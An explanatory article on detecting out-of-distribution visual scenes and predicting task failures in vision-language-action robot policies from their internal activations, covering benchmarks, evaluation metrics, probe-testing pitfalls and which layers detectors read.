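# Detecting out-of-distribution visual scenes from the internal activations of vision-language-action models

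## What makes a scene out of distribution for a vision-language-action model?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands for a robot. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of robots carrying out tasks. The resulting model is called the robot's policy because it chooses the robot's actions. It can do well in scenes that resemble its demonstrations but fail when someone moves a camera. Researchers call an input out of distribution (OOD) when it differs in some stated respect from the data the policy learned from. They have tried to detect such inputs from the policy's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute while turning an image into an action. The policy already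 computes these activations, so a detector that reads them needs no extra sensor or second large model.

### One control step

Researchers in this area often run tests on OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters that was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes how it works. Suppose the model controls a simulated arm at a table with a black bowl, a cookie box and a plate, and is instructed to pick up the bowl beside the cookie box and put it on the plate.

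The camera delivers an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each divide it into 256 patches and compute a vector for every patch. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced a faster successor called OpenVLA-OFT, gives this patch count. OpenVLA joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector converts the result into a vector that a language model can accept in place of a word. Each patch is now a token, one position in the network's sequence. The instruction adds more tokens, and the whole sequence passes through the 32 layers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from that token and the ones before it. By the late layers, a vector at the end of the sequence can combine information about the bowl, the plate and the instruction. Each vector holds 4,096 numbers,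 so across the 32 layers the image patches alone yield more than 33 million activation values per control step, and a detector has to pick some of them.

OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The developers divided the usual range of each number, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model emits seven tokens, software converts them back into numbers, the arm moves, and the camera takes the next image. On a consumer graphics card, this happens about six times a second. The model keeps no history. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes its input at each step as one image and the instruction. The policy's input on a fourth attempt at a grasp can therefore look just like its input on the first.

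Other VLAs differ mostly in how they produce their output. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that first writes a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate". A separate, smaller set of weights, the action expert, then refines random noise in ten steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. The robot carries out the chunk at 50 commands a second. A detector for π0.5 can therefore use activations from the vision-language part, the action expert or both. It also has to account for the arm acting partly on an image from a moment ago.

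### Why the policy raises no alarm of its own

Both models learn by imitation. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to maximise

E₍ₐ,ₒ,ₗ₎∼D [ log π_θ(a | o, l) ],

the average log-probability that the policy π assigns to the demonstrated action a, given the observation o and the instruction l. The average runs over the demonstrations D and over nothing else. For an image unlike anything in D the formula makes no demand at all, and the policy still has to answer. OpenVLA's vocabulary has no token for an unfamiliar scene, and its developers computed the training loss on the action tokens only. The bins add a further disguise, because they cover only the range of ordinary training movements: a command issued in a hopelessly strange scene is still, number by number, a normal-looking command. One might hope that the probabilities over the bins would at least flatten out when the input is strange.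 Perhaps they sometimes do, but the training objective gives no guarantee of it.

A policy's own actions can also take it out of distribution. If the gripper closes a centimetre short of a bowl's rim, for example, the next image may show the arm in a position where no demonstrator put it. The policy is then likely to choose a slightly worse action, which makes the following image even less familiar. Demonstrations offer limited help because they mostly show tasks going well. Black and colleagues kept only successful episodes of robot data for the second stage of π0.5's training. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) describes an experiment built around the same loop. The experiment altered only the images given to OpenVLA and left the simulated objects, physics and starting positions unchanged. The robot's paths could still diverge,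 because each action taken on an altered image changed the scene in the next one. A check on the first image alone therefore cannot detect a scene that starts out familiar and drifts out of distribution later.

### Unfamiliar relative to a reference set

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes OOD detection as telling unfamiliar inputs apart from an in-distribution reference. Whether a scene is out of distribution therefore depends on which data serves as the reference. For a VLA, the reference could be at least three datasets: the large mixture used for pretraining, the smaller set used for fine-tuning on a particular robot, or the demonstrations of the single task at hand.

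Whether a scene is out of distribution depends on which training data it is compared with. If the camera in the bowl-and-plate task moves 30 degrees around the table, the new angle is outside a fine-tuning set recorded from one fixed viewpoint, but it is probably unremarkable relative to OpenVLA's pretraining data. That data came from a collection of more than 70 robot datasets recorded in many places, from which OpenVLA's developers kept only the manipulation datasets that had a third-person camera. If the camera stays in place but the bowl sits where a different task in the same fine-tuning set has it, the scene is inside the fine-tuning data but outside the demonstrations of this task.

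An experiment by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, shows how much the choice of reference set can matter. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful trajectories that included shifted scenes, and its success under changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The reference set had changed, but the test scenes had not, and the added training views stayed 5 degrees away from the test views. The new data contained no shifted starting positions of the arm, and success under those shifts rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports similar results for a world-action model, a related kind of policy that also learns to predict what will happen in the scene. Its success on the shifted scenes was 80.2% after training on the original data and 91.8% after training on shifted data, but only the first figure measures performance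 on unfamiliar scenes.

The meaning of "out-of-distribution" also varies from paper to paper. Black and colleagues use it for objects from categories that the training data lacked, so they count a plate of a new design as in-distribution, even in a kitchen the robot has never visited. For a policy fine-tuned on one simulated table, the same plate would be far outside the training distribution.

### Kinds of shift, and what they cost

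Much of the measurement in this field uses LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks. Robustness studies commonly use 40 of them, in four suites of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025, several policies succeeded on more than 95% of attempts at these tasks under conditions close to those of their training. Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus to test how well such policies perform when the conditions change. Its seven categories of perturbation fall into three broad groups.

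Four of the categories change the scene's appearance but leave the objects where they were. The camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene or tilts by 2 to 10 degrees. The light changes colour, direction, highlights or shadows. The walls and table get new textures from a set of 950. Simulated sensor noise adds blur, fog or distortion like that of patterned glass. The fifth category, layout, adds objects from a pool of 416 or moves the target object. The last two leave the objects and their surroundings unchanged. In one, a language model rewrites the instruction, and in the other, the arm starts from different joint angles.

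Fei and colleagues first ran ten models from 2024 and 2025 on a pool of 14,000 candidate scenes. On average, success fell by 62 percentage points when the camera changed and by 60 when the arm's starting position changed. It fell by 40 points with sensor noise, about 30 each with changes in layout and light, 25 with rewritten instructions and 23 with new backgrounds. They then removed the scenes that all or most models had solved and balanced the rest, which left 10,030. The finished benchmark therefore leans towards hard scenes, and its success rates don't measure how likely a model is to fail in an arbitrary kitchen.

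The table gives success rates in per cent on that finished benchmark. The π0.5 figures are from an earlier robustness study, as reported in *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on another world-action model. The other perturbed results are from Fei and colleagues. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and the OpenVLA-OFT shown is the version trained on all four suites together.

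| Condition | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after training on shifted scenes | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 76.5 | 94.2 | 97.6 | not reported | 96.9 |
| Camera | 0.8 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 75.4 |
| Arm's starting position | 3.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 77.5 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Light | 8.1 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 96.9 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
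| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| All perturbed scenes | 15.6 | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 85.7 |

The drop in a policy's performance does not track how much the image changes. New wallpaper changes many pixels but hurts most of these policies only slightly, while starting the arm in a slightly different pose changes few pixels and makes π0 fail nearly all its tasks. Fei and colleagues suggest that camera and pose changes hurt because they alter the spatial relation between what the policy sees and how it must move. A second camera on the robot's wrist explains some of the resilience to lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, making its image highly unfamiliar, three of the models still completed 43 to 67% of their tasks using the wrist view.

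Among layout changes, adding objects made only a marginal difference to several models, but moving the target object greatly reduced performance. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies had partly memorised where objects stand. The mild effect of rewriting instructions is not good evidence of robustness either, because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. Another test combined familiar elements in a new way by naming a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the old target.

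Newer results are better, though how much better depends on the test. π0.5 clearly outperforms the earlier models in the table. But *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of the older π0 that reached 61.0% under camera changes, against 13.8% in the original test, so some of these gaps may reflect the particular trained copy or the set-up more than the design. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 perturbations at three strengths to seven VLAs and found that success fell from between 79 and 97% to between 40 and 63%. π0.5 fell from 97.0 to 62.7%, a far steeper drop than on LIBERO-Plus. The perturbations include some that no camera could show at the outset, such as a delay between command and movement, which on average left the models with less than half of their normal success. The same shift can also affect models very differently. The strongest motion blur left π0.5 with 0.5% of its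 normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%.

### Three questions about one moved camera

In the bowl-and-plate example with the camera moved around the table, whether the scene is unfamiliar depends on the image and a reference set, so it can be determined before the arm moves. A detector of unfamiliar scenes typically computes a novelty score, which rises as an activation gets further from those seen on training data.

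One can also ask whether the task will fail. The answer depends on the scene, the policy, and what happens over the next few hundred steps. On LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA fails nearly every time when the camera is changed, while π0.5 fails about one time in four. A detector that answers this question is called a failure predictor, and it is trained or evaluated on the outcomes of rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the first image to success or the time limit.

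Whether the task has already failed is a third question, and it is hard to settle because the robot may recover. If the bowl slips from the gripper, the arm may pick it up again. Mahato and Ren dated a failure to the first time the robot took the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, and used the time limit when none of these occurred. They discarded the event if the rollout later succeeded, so the moment of failure in their data can be determined only afterwards.

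Novelty and failure do not always occur together. Mahato and Ren point out that an unusual view may be harmless and a familiar one may come just before a failure, and Zhu and colleagues recorded both successes and failures under every kind of shift they tried. A detector that flags every moved camera would always be right that the view is novel, but using those flags to predict that π0.5 will fail would be wrong about three times out of four.

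## How is a detector judged?

To evaluate a detector, researchers must first decide whether the positive cases are the shifted scenes or the failed rollouts. The same detector scores can look good against one set of labels and mediocre against the other, as ten invented rollouts show.

Each rollout lasts at most 200 steps. The detector computes a score at every step, and the table lists each rollout's highest. In the four failed rollouts, the score stays at 0.05 until the step shown, then jumps to its peak and remains there. Real scores fluctuate, but using a single jump simplifies the arithmetic. Failure onset is the step at which the mistake that makes the rollout fail becomes apparent.

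| Rollout | Camera moved | Outcome | Highest score | Score jumps at step | Failure onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | failed | 0.95 | 40 | 80 |
| B | yes | succeeded | 0.90 | – | – |
| C | yes | failed | 0.80 | 120 | 100 |
| D | no | failed | 0.70 | 60 | 90 |
| E | yes | succeeded | 0.60 | – | – |
| F | yes | succeeded | 0.50 | – | – |
| G | no | failed | 0.40 | 140 | 110 |
| H | no | succeeded | 0.30 | – | – |
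| I | no | succeeded | 0.20 | – | – |
| J | no | succeeded | 0.10 | – | – |

A rollout's highest score determines its rank because a single threshold crossing raises an alarm. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure predictor based on VLA activations, ranks rollouts the same way.

### Alarms at one threshold

With the threshold at 0.55, the detector raises an alarm on rollouts A to E. If the target is failure, it catches three of the four failures, so its true-positive rate, also called recall, is 75%. It also raises an alarm on two of the six successes, so its false-alarm rate is 33%. Three of its five alarms were for failures, so its precision is 60%. Many papers also report balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of successes without an alarm, which is 71% here.

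If the labels instead mark whether the camera was moved, the same detector's five alarms catch four of the five moved cameras and wrongly flag one of the five unmoved ones. The true-positive rate is then 80%, the false-alarm rate 20% and the precision 80%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether false alarms are counted by step or by rollout. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, counts a successful rollout as a false positive if the detector warns at any step in it. If ten of the 200 steps in a successful rollout cross the threshold, the false-alarm rate for that rollout is 5% by step and 100% by rollout. *FailureSpot* (2026), which describes a detector meant to identify when failures occur, reports separate results for rollouts and for single steps.

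### All thresholds at once

The threshold of 0.55 was arbitrary, and ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With failure as the target, the four failures and six successes form 24 pairs. A outranks all six successes, C and D outrank five each, and G outranks three, so 19 of the 24 pairs are ordered correctly, or 0.79. With the moved camera as the target, the same scores order 23 of 25 pairs correctly, or 0.92. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5 in either case.

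The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision instead. One common way to compute it is to lower the threshold gradually, record the precision each time the detector flags another failure, and average the results. Here the precision is 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C, 3/4 at D and 4/7 at G, and the average is 0.75.

Suppose the policy now becomes more reliable, so that each successful row in the table occurs ten times. There are 60 successes and still four failures. The true-positive rate, the false-alarm rate and ROC-AUC stay exactly where they were, because each of them compares proportions within the two groups. Precision mixes the groups. At the 0.55 threshold there are now 20 false alarms for the same three correct ones, so precision drops to 13%, and the area under the curve falls from 0.75 to 0.38. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification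 in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, write the dependence out with Bayes' rule:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where π is the share of rollouts that fail, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-alarm rate. A detector that scores at random has an expected precision of π at every threshold, so its area is also about π. An area of 0.38 would thus be slightly worse than chance in the original ten rollouts, where 40% failed, but about six times better than chance in the enlarged set. Without the share of positives, the number means very little.

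### Was the alarm early enough?

None of these measures accounts for how early an alarm comes. The simplest one that does is detection time, the point at which the score first crosses the threshold in a failed rollout. As fractions of the 200 steps, the alarms in A, C and D come at 0.20, 0.60 and 0.30, an average of 0.37. But an average over caught failures can improve when the detector catches fewer of them. If the threshold rises to 0.85, the detector catches only A, and the average falls to 0.20. *SAFE* avoids this by giving a missed failure a detection time of 1, the end of the rollout. The average is then 0.53 at the 0.55 threshold and 0.80 at the 0.85 threshold.

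A low threshold creates a second loophole. If the threshold drops to 0.05, the alarm sounds at step zero in all ten rollouts. The detector then catches every failure with a detection time of zero, but it is useless because it also flags every successful rollout. Any measure of speed must therefore penalize false alarms too.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does so with a timestep-weighted accuracy. Each caught failure scores the fraction of the rollout that was left when the alarm came, each success without an alarm scores 1, and the total is divided by the number of rollouts. At the 0.55 threshold that gives (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.7 + 4) / 10 = 0.59, against 0.40 for a detector that always raises an alarm at step zero. But a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0.60, because most rollouts succeed. The paper therefore reports a balanced version, in which failures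 and successes carry equal weight. The example detector then gets 0.57, and the detectors that always or never raise an alarm both get 0.50.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, wanted a measure that did not depend on one threshold. They also count a miss as detection at the end, on the reasoning that the time limit would reveal the failure anyway. For every threshold they compute the precision P and the penalized detection time PDT, averaged over all failed rollouts, and they discard any threshold that another one beats on both. Then they add up

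AUCPDT = Σₖ (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) · PDTₖ,

the area under the penalized detection time curve, where lower is better. Four thresholds survive in the example:

| Threshold | Precision | Penalized detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (always on) | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The area is 0.17 × 0.45 + 0.18 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.80, or about 0.37. It starts at a precision of 0.40, which is both the failure rate and the permanent alarm's precision, so that alarm's perfect speed does not reduce the area. A detector that could do no better than the permanent alarm would have a detection time of 1 at every higher precision and an area of 0.60, the worst possible. The worst value is always one minus the failure rate, so it is larger for policies that fail less often, and areas for policies with different failure rates are not directly comparable.

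An alarm halfway through a rollout may still be too late to help. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore count only failures flagged at or before their onset when they evaluate VLA-TuG, their failure predictor. In the example, A and D qualify, C's alarm comes 20 steps after the mistake, and G has no alarm, so this early true-positive rate is 50%. They plot this rate against the false-alarm rate and take the area under the curve up to a false-alarm rate of 40%, rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 100. A detector that tossed a coin at step zero would get 20.

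Comparing averages can hide late alarms. *FailureSpot* compares the detector's alarm times with the average onset of failure. In the invented rollouts, the average alarm comes at step 73, 22 steps before the average onset at step 95, but the detector warns in time for only half the failures.

A person or a model must also label the time of the onset. Podolinsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini model make a rough estimate from videos of the rollouts and then refine it on a slowed clip. If there was no single mistake, the onset was the moment a human operator would take over, and if the robot was merely too slow, it was the end of the rollout. Seligmann and colleagues object that such labels take a lot of work and are arbitrary when a policy may retry. Their own measure does not require onset labels.

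The disagreement affects how one interprets an early alarm. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) set the onset of a failure using the stages of the task. The onset was the earlier of the last time the robot dropped the object and the step by which most successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. They reported that 7 to 21% of their best monitor's alarms on OpenVLA came before the onset, against 29 to 38% for a comparison monitor in two of the suites. They considered the lower share better because they thought a very early alarm probably reflects some incidental difference between episodes. Podolinsky and colleagues would have counted the same alarms as successes. To settle which view is right, one would have to check how often the monitor gives similar alarms in rollouts that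 succeed.

### The clock as a failure predictor

In LIBERO, a success ends the rollout, while a failure usually runs to the time limit, so a detector can score well by tracking duration alone. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT 500 times on LIBERO's Spatial tasks with an extra mug in the scene, and 51 rollouts failed. A detector that only counted calls to the policy reached a ROC-AUC of 0.999 for failure.

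A detector can look better than it is when failures last longer than successes, even if it doesn't track elapsed time. For example, a detector that outputs pure noise and has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold at each step raises an alarm in 63% of successes that end after 100 steps and in 87% of failures that last 200. Taking the highest score over a whole rollout can cause this error, because longer rollouts have more chances to cross the threshold.

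Li and colleagues used two remedies. First, they scored every rollout on only its first five policy calls. The four signals they compared then had ROC-AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60. Only one of the four used activations. It added noise to the activations and measured how much the chosen action changed. Its ROC-AUC was 0.51, with a confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.59, which includes chance. Second, at each call they compared only the rollouts still running. By about the twelfth call, the activation signal and a check on the consistency of successive actions had reached 0.70 to 0.79. These later figures come from 85 to 175 rollouts, in which slow successes are over-represented.

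Zhu and colleagues also had fewer rollouts left to score at later steps. Their failure predictor's ROC-AUC on 1,400 shifted rollouts rose from 0.685 at step 10 to 0.768 at step 30 and 0.850 at step 60, but by step 200 only seven successes were left. They also scored a fixed group of rollouts by progress, and ROC-AUC rose from 0.833 a quarter of the way through to 0.982 at the end. However, progress can't be calculated while the robot is working, because a rollout's length depends on its outcome. If failures run to the step limit, a quarter of a failed rollout also covers more steps than a quarter of a successful one.

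Scoring only the opening frames of each attempt can miss failures that happen later. Ahmed and colleagues scored LingBot-VLA this way on two tasks where failed attempts always ran to the limit, and they checked that length alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.50 on those frames. In one task, lifting a pot, most failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, beyond the frames they scored. Their monitor's ROC-AUC of 0.58 on that task is little evidence of how it would perform on later frames. For OpenVLA, they added a sensible baseline, an alarm that sounds once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. This alarm sounded 49 to 158 steps after the onset of failure, while their activation monitor took 10 to 28 steps.

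### A probe on OpenVLA's sixteenth layer

Mahato and Ren's experiment illustrates most of these issues. They ran OpenVLA 20 times on each of five tasks from LIBERO's Long suite, using one random seed, for 100 rollouts per condition. One condition used clean images. The others covered part of the image with a black rectangle, simulated camera jitter by shifting the image horizontally or vertically, or rescaled the colours. OpenVLA succeeded in 57% of clean rollouts and 17% of occluded ones. The colour shift caused no failures, so the detectors could not be scored on it.

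Mahato and Ren recorded an activation vector from layers 8, 10 and 16 at every step and fitted two kinds of monitor. The simpler one averaged the activations within each episode, took the difference between the failure and success means, and scored each new activation by how far it lay in that direction. The other was a logistic probe, a small classifier that weights each number in the activation and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Its positive examples were steps shortly before a logged failure, and its negative examples were steps from successful rollouts and from much earlier in failed ones. The fit left out the steps in between. By default, "shortly before" meant within 20 steps, but the evaluation used 15, a mismatch that Mahato and Ren point out.

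On failed occluded rollouts the two monitors did as follows:

| Layer | Logistic probe, ROC-AUC | Logistic probe, precision-recall area | Difference of means, ROC-AUC | Difference of means, precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.952 | 0.229 | 0.666 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 0.092 | 0.585 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.654 | 0.057 |

Another monitor measured how much the action varied when the image was jittered slightly, without using activations. It scored 0.496, no better than chance.

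The 0.972 measures how well the probe ranked the steps just before a failure above earlier ones. Every rollout in that test was occluded and failed, so the score does not measure how well the probe separates rollouts that will fail from those that will succeed, or unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones.

The precision-recall area of 0.352 is better than it looks by comparison, because the positives were rare. The weakest monitor in the table ranked steps only a little better than chance and had an area of 0.035, which suggests that about 3% of the steps were positive. A random ranking would then have an area of about 0.03, so 0.352 is roughly ten times chance. It still implies many false alarms at most thresholds.

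Mahato and Ren turned the scores into warnings by setting a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a clean run. A warning began after two consecutive scores above the threshold, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. Even with these limits, the layer-16 probe started an average of 3.32 warnings per clean episode. In a clean episode of 300 steps, about 15 steps (5%) should score above the threshold, and if they come in small clusters, they would produce about three warnings. Some warnings may have been justified, since "clean" describes the image and 43% of clean rollouts failed. If the episodes used for this count failed at the same rate, one justified warning per failure would account for only about an eighth of the total.

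### How a test can flatter a probe

Mahato and Ren acknowledge that their 0.972 comes from a lenient test, because the fitting and evaluation rollouts shared tasks, object layouts, starting states and random seed. Splitting the data by episode doesn't help when the evaluation run recreates the fitting run, since a probe may do well by memorizing it. Li and colleagues ran the same OpenVLA-OFT configuration twice from the same 500 starting states, and the outcome differed in only 4% of episodes, which suggests how close such reruns can be.

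Neighbouring frames cause a similar problem inside a single rollout, because the image and the activations hardly change from one step to the next. If someone shuffles all the steps and sets a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test step will closely resemble a training step. Putting each rollout entirely in either the training set or the test set prevents that, but the number of steps still exaggerates the evidence. With 83 failed occluded rollouts and 15 positive steps in each, there would be 1,245 positive steps but only 83 failures, all from five tasks. Confidence intervals should therefore be computed by resampling rollouts or, preferably, tasks. Li and colleagues found that resampling tasks widened the intervals around their success rates.

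Thresholds can leak information too. A threshold set at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the steps used to set it. The false-alarm rate on those steps therefore mostly reflects the choice of percentile, and the rate on new episodes may be quite different. Mahato and Ren call for setting thresholds on separate clean data for this reason. Podolinsky and colleagues split the rollouts of their training tasks into 65% for fitting the probe, 15% for choosing its best version, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for testing.

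A probe may also learn to recognise the perturbation. If Mahato and Ren's clean and occluded rollouts were pooled, a detector that responded only to the black rectangle would flag 83 of the 126 failures and 17 of the 74 successes. Its ROC-AUC for predicting failure would be 0.71, although it could not tell one occluded rollout from another. Mahato and Ren removed this shortcut by testing within occluded rollouts. When they applied the occlusion-trained probe to failed rollouts with camera jitter, without refitting it, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.689. This is still above chance, so the probe had evidently learned something besides black rectangles. Mahato and Ren allow that it may still be detecting poor image quality in general, or how far the task has progressed. Progress is a real concern because the steps just before a failure, which the probe must score higher, are by definition later than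 the steps they are compared with.

### What a sound split holds out

A fair test needs starting states that were not used to fit the probe. In their OpenVLA experiments, Ahmed and colleagues also held out a task. In each LIBERO suite, they fitted their monitor on nine tasks, using 12 of the 20 starting states, and tested it on the other eight states and on a tenth task.

Which detector scores best can depend on how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues built three splits from 218 tasks in LIBERO-X, another extension of LIBERO. The mildest held out single tasks, though similar ones could remain in training. The next held out combinations of skill and object type, though each could appear separately in training. The hardest held out a whole skill, such as pushing a button. On that split, the early-detection area for VLA-TuG was 68 on new rollouts of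 familiar tasks and 39 on the unseen skill. A version of *SAFE*'s detector fell from 63 to 30. A detector that compared distances to past failures and successes had the best result on familiar tasks, 71, but dropped to 16 on the unseen skill, below the 20 that a coin toss at step zero would score.

The test must also use a kind of shift that the detector was not fitted on, because nobody can list in advance everything that might change in front of a robot. Mahato and Ren fitted their detector on occlusion and tested it on camera jitter. Another option is to leave out each kind of shift in turn. Mahato and Ren's jitter test kept the same tasks, starting states and seed, so their result of 0.689 may still be optimistic for a new kind of shift in a new task.

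## Which internal activations are read?

Mahato and Ren tried three of OpenVLA's 32 layers and got their best results from layer 16. Other researchers use activations from different places, ranging from the image tokens to the last layer before the robot's command. The choice of activations limits what a detector can find, because a change in the scene can affect the detector's score only if it alters the vectors the detector uses.

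### From image patches to actions

OpenVLA's two vision encoders produce the earliest useful activations. They split the image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and process them without the instruction as input. The resulting patch vectors can change with a new tablecloth, a moved camera or an extra mug, but they don't depend on whether the mug is relevant to the task. They therefore seem better suited to detecting unfamiliar scenes than to predicting failure.

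The projector handles each patch separately, so it can lose detail but can't add anything about the rest of the scene. Zhu and colleagues use token embeddings in the first stage of their detector, which flags unfamiliar scenes. They average the first camera image's tokens and the text tokens separately, then join the two averages into a vector of 8,192 numbers. They do this once, before the robot moves, so this stage misses anything that changes later.

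Inside the language model, tokens draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. OpenVLA's image tokens come before the instruction, so the instruction doesn't affect them at any layer. A detector that reads only the image tokens therefore cannot detect an unfamiliar instruction paired with a familiar scene. Ahmed and colleagues use a layer near the middle of the language model, where they think the activations represent the scene well, and keep each token's vector separate.

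Podolinsky and colleagues use layer 16 of GR00T-N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA, and layer 18 of π0.5. The action expert of π0.5 draws on keys and values, which are vectors that each layer of the vision-language part computes from its input. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that the policy discards the output of the last of these layers. They number the layers from 0 to 17, so if Podolinsky and colleagues count from 1, layer 18 is the last layer and VLA-TuG uses an output that the action expert never receives. A disturbance that appeared only in that output would then not affect the robot's movements. The output can still reflect the scene, since it comes from the same tokens. VLA-TuG's early-detection area for failures of π0.5 was 75 on familiar tasks and 48 on new ones, on the scale where a coin toss at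 step zero gets 20.

OpenVLA predicts the first number of the movement from the final-layer vector of the prompt's last token, which can draw on the whole image and instruction. Zhu and colleagues use this vector in their second stage, which predicts failure. The predictor in *SAFE* uses the final-layer vectors from which the model predicts all seven action tokens, and the first of these vectors should be the same one. These vectors contain what the model needs to choose a movement, and two scenes that call for the same movement may produce nearly identical vectors. *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference* (2025) examined attention, which determines how much one token draws on another. Attention covered much of the image while the model processed the prompt but concentrated on small regions while the model generated the action. An odd object in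 a far corner may therefore hardly affect the action tokens.

In π0, the action expert has a vector for each future action at each refinement step. *SAFE* reads these vectors just before the expert converts them into a velocity, the direction in which to adjust the noisy action. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reads them at the same point in π0 and π0.5 but keeps only those from the last refinement step. Seligmann and colleagues also use the features just before the expert's last layer, and fix the noise so that only the observation can change them.

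Vectors from late layers can carry a good deal of information about failure. *SAFE* plots the last-layer vectors of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that generates its actions as tokens. Vectors from failed rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region, and the vectors from one rollout moved there after the robot dropped a pot. When this policy failed, the arm usually ended up in a strange position outside the camera's view, so the region may reflect the visible aftermath of a failure more than its cause. OpenVLA's failures instead formed many small clusters, because the robot froze in different poses. On a real arm, the plots did not separate successes from failures.

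The vision-language activations of π0.5 also reflect how far a task has progressed. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes linear probes that estimate progress from these activations. The probes are trained only on demonstrations, and a monitor flags rollouts that depart from the expected course.

| Monitor | Policy | Activations | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, first stage | OpenVLA | Token embeddings of the first input, with one mean for the image and one for the text | Unfamiliar scene |
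| Zhu and colleagues, second stage | OpenVLA | Final layer at the last prompt token, averaged over time from step 10 | Failure |
| Mahato and Ren | OpenVLA | Layers 8, 10 and 16, one vector per step | Imminent failure |
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5, LingBot-VLA | Layer near the middle, every token separately | Failure |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 | Layer 18 or 16, with one mean per camera and one for the instruction | Failure, before its onset |
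| *Progress Probes P²* | π0.5 | Vision-language activations | Departure from expected progress |
| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, π0-FAST, π0 | Last layer, vectors behind the actions, pooled | Failure |
| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA | Action tokens, averaged over tokens and layers | Failure |
| Park and colleagues | π0, π0.5 | Action expert's last layer at the final refinement step | Failure |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Policies with an action expert | Action expert's last layer, every token separately | Failure |

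Only the first row concerns the unfamiliar scene itself.

### Averaging over tokens

Several of these monitors average many tokens into one vector. If a small new object changes one of OpenVLA's 256 image tokens by 10 units and leaves the others unchanged, the mean moves by 10/256, or about 0.04. A mug 56 pixels wide and high can cover 16 patches. If each of those 16 tokens moves by 10 units, the mean moves by about 0.63 when they all move in the same direction and about 0.16 when their directions are unrelated.

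Whether a shift of 0.04 is noticeable depends on how much the mean varies between ordinary scenes, which averaging also reduces. If the 256 tokens vary independently, the mean varies 1/16 as much as a single token (16 is the square root of 256). Averaging shrinks a change in one token to 1/256 of its size, so the change is 16 times harder to detect in the mean than in the token itself. If a moved camera shifts all 256 tokens by 10 units in the same direction, the mean also shifts by 10 units, and the change is 16 times easier to detect. Real tokens tend to vary together, so averaging removes less of the ordinary variation. This reduces the gain for a moved camera and makes a small object even harder to detect.

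Averaging also discards each patch vector's place in the image. If a bowl moves across the table and its patch vectors move with it unchanged, the mean stays the same. In practice, the vectors depend partly on their position and surroundings, so the mean probably keeps some trace of the move. Losing position could matter, because Fei and colleagues found that policies did much worse when the target object had moved.

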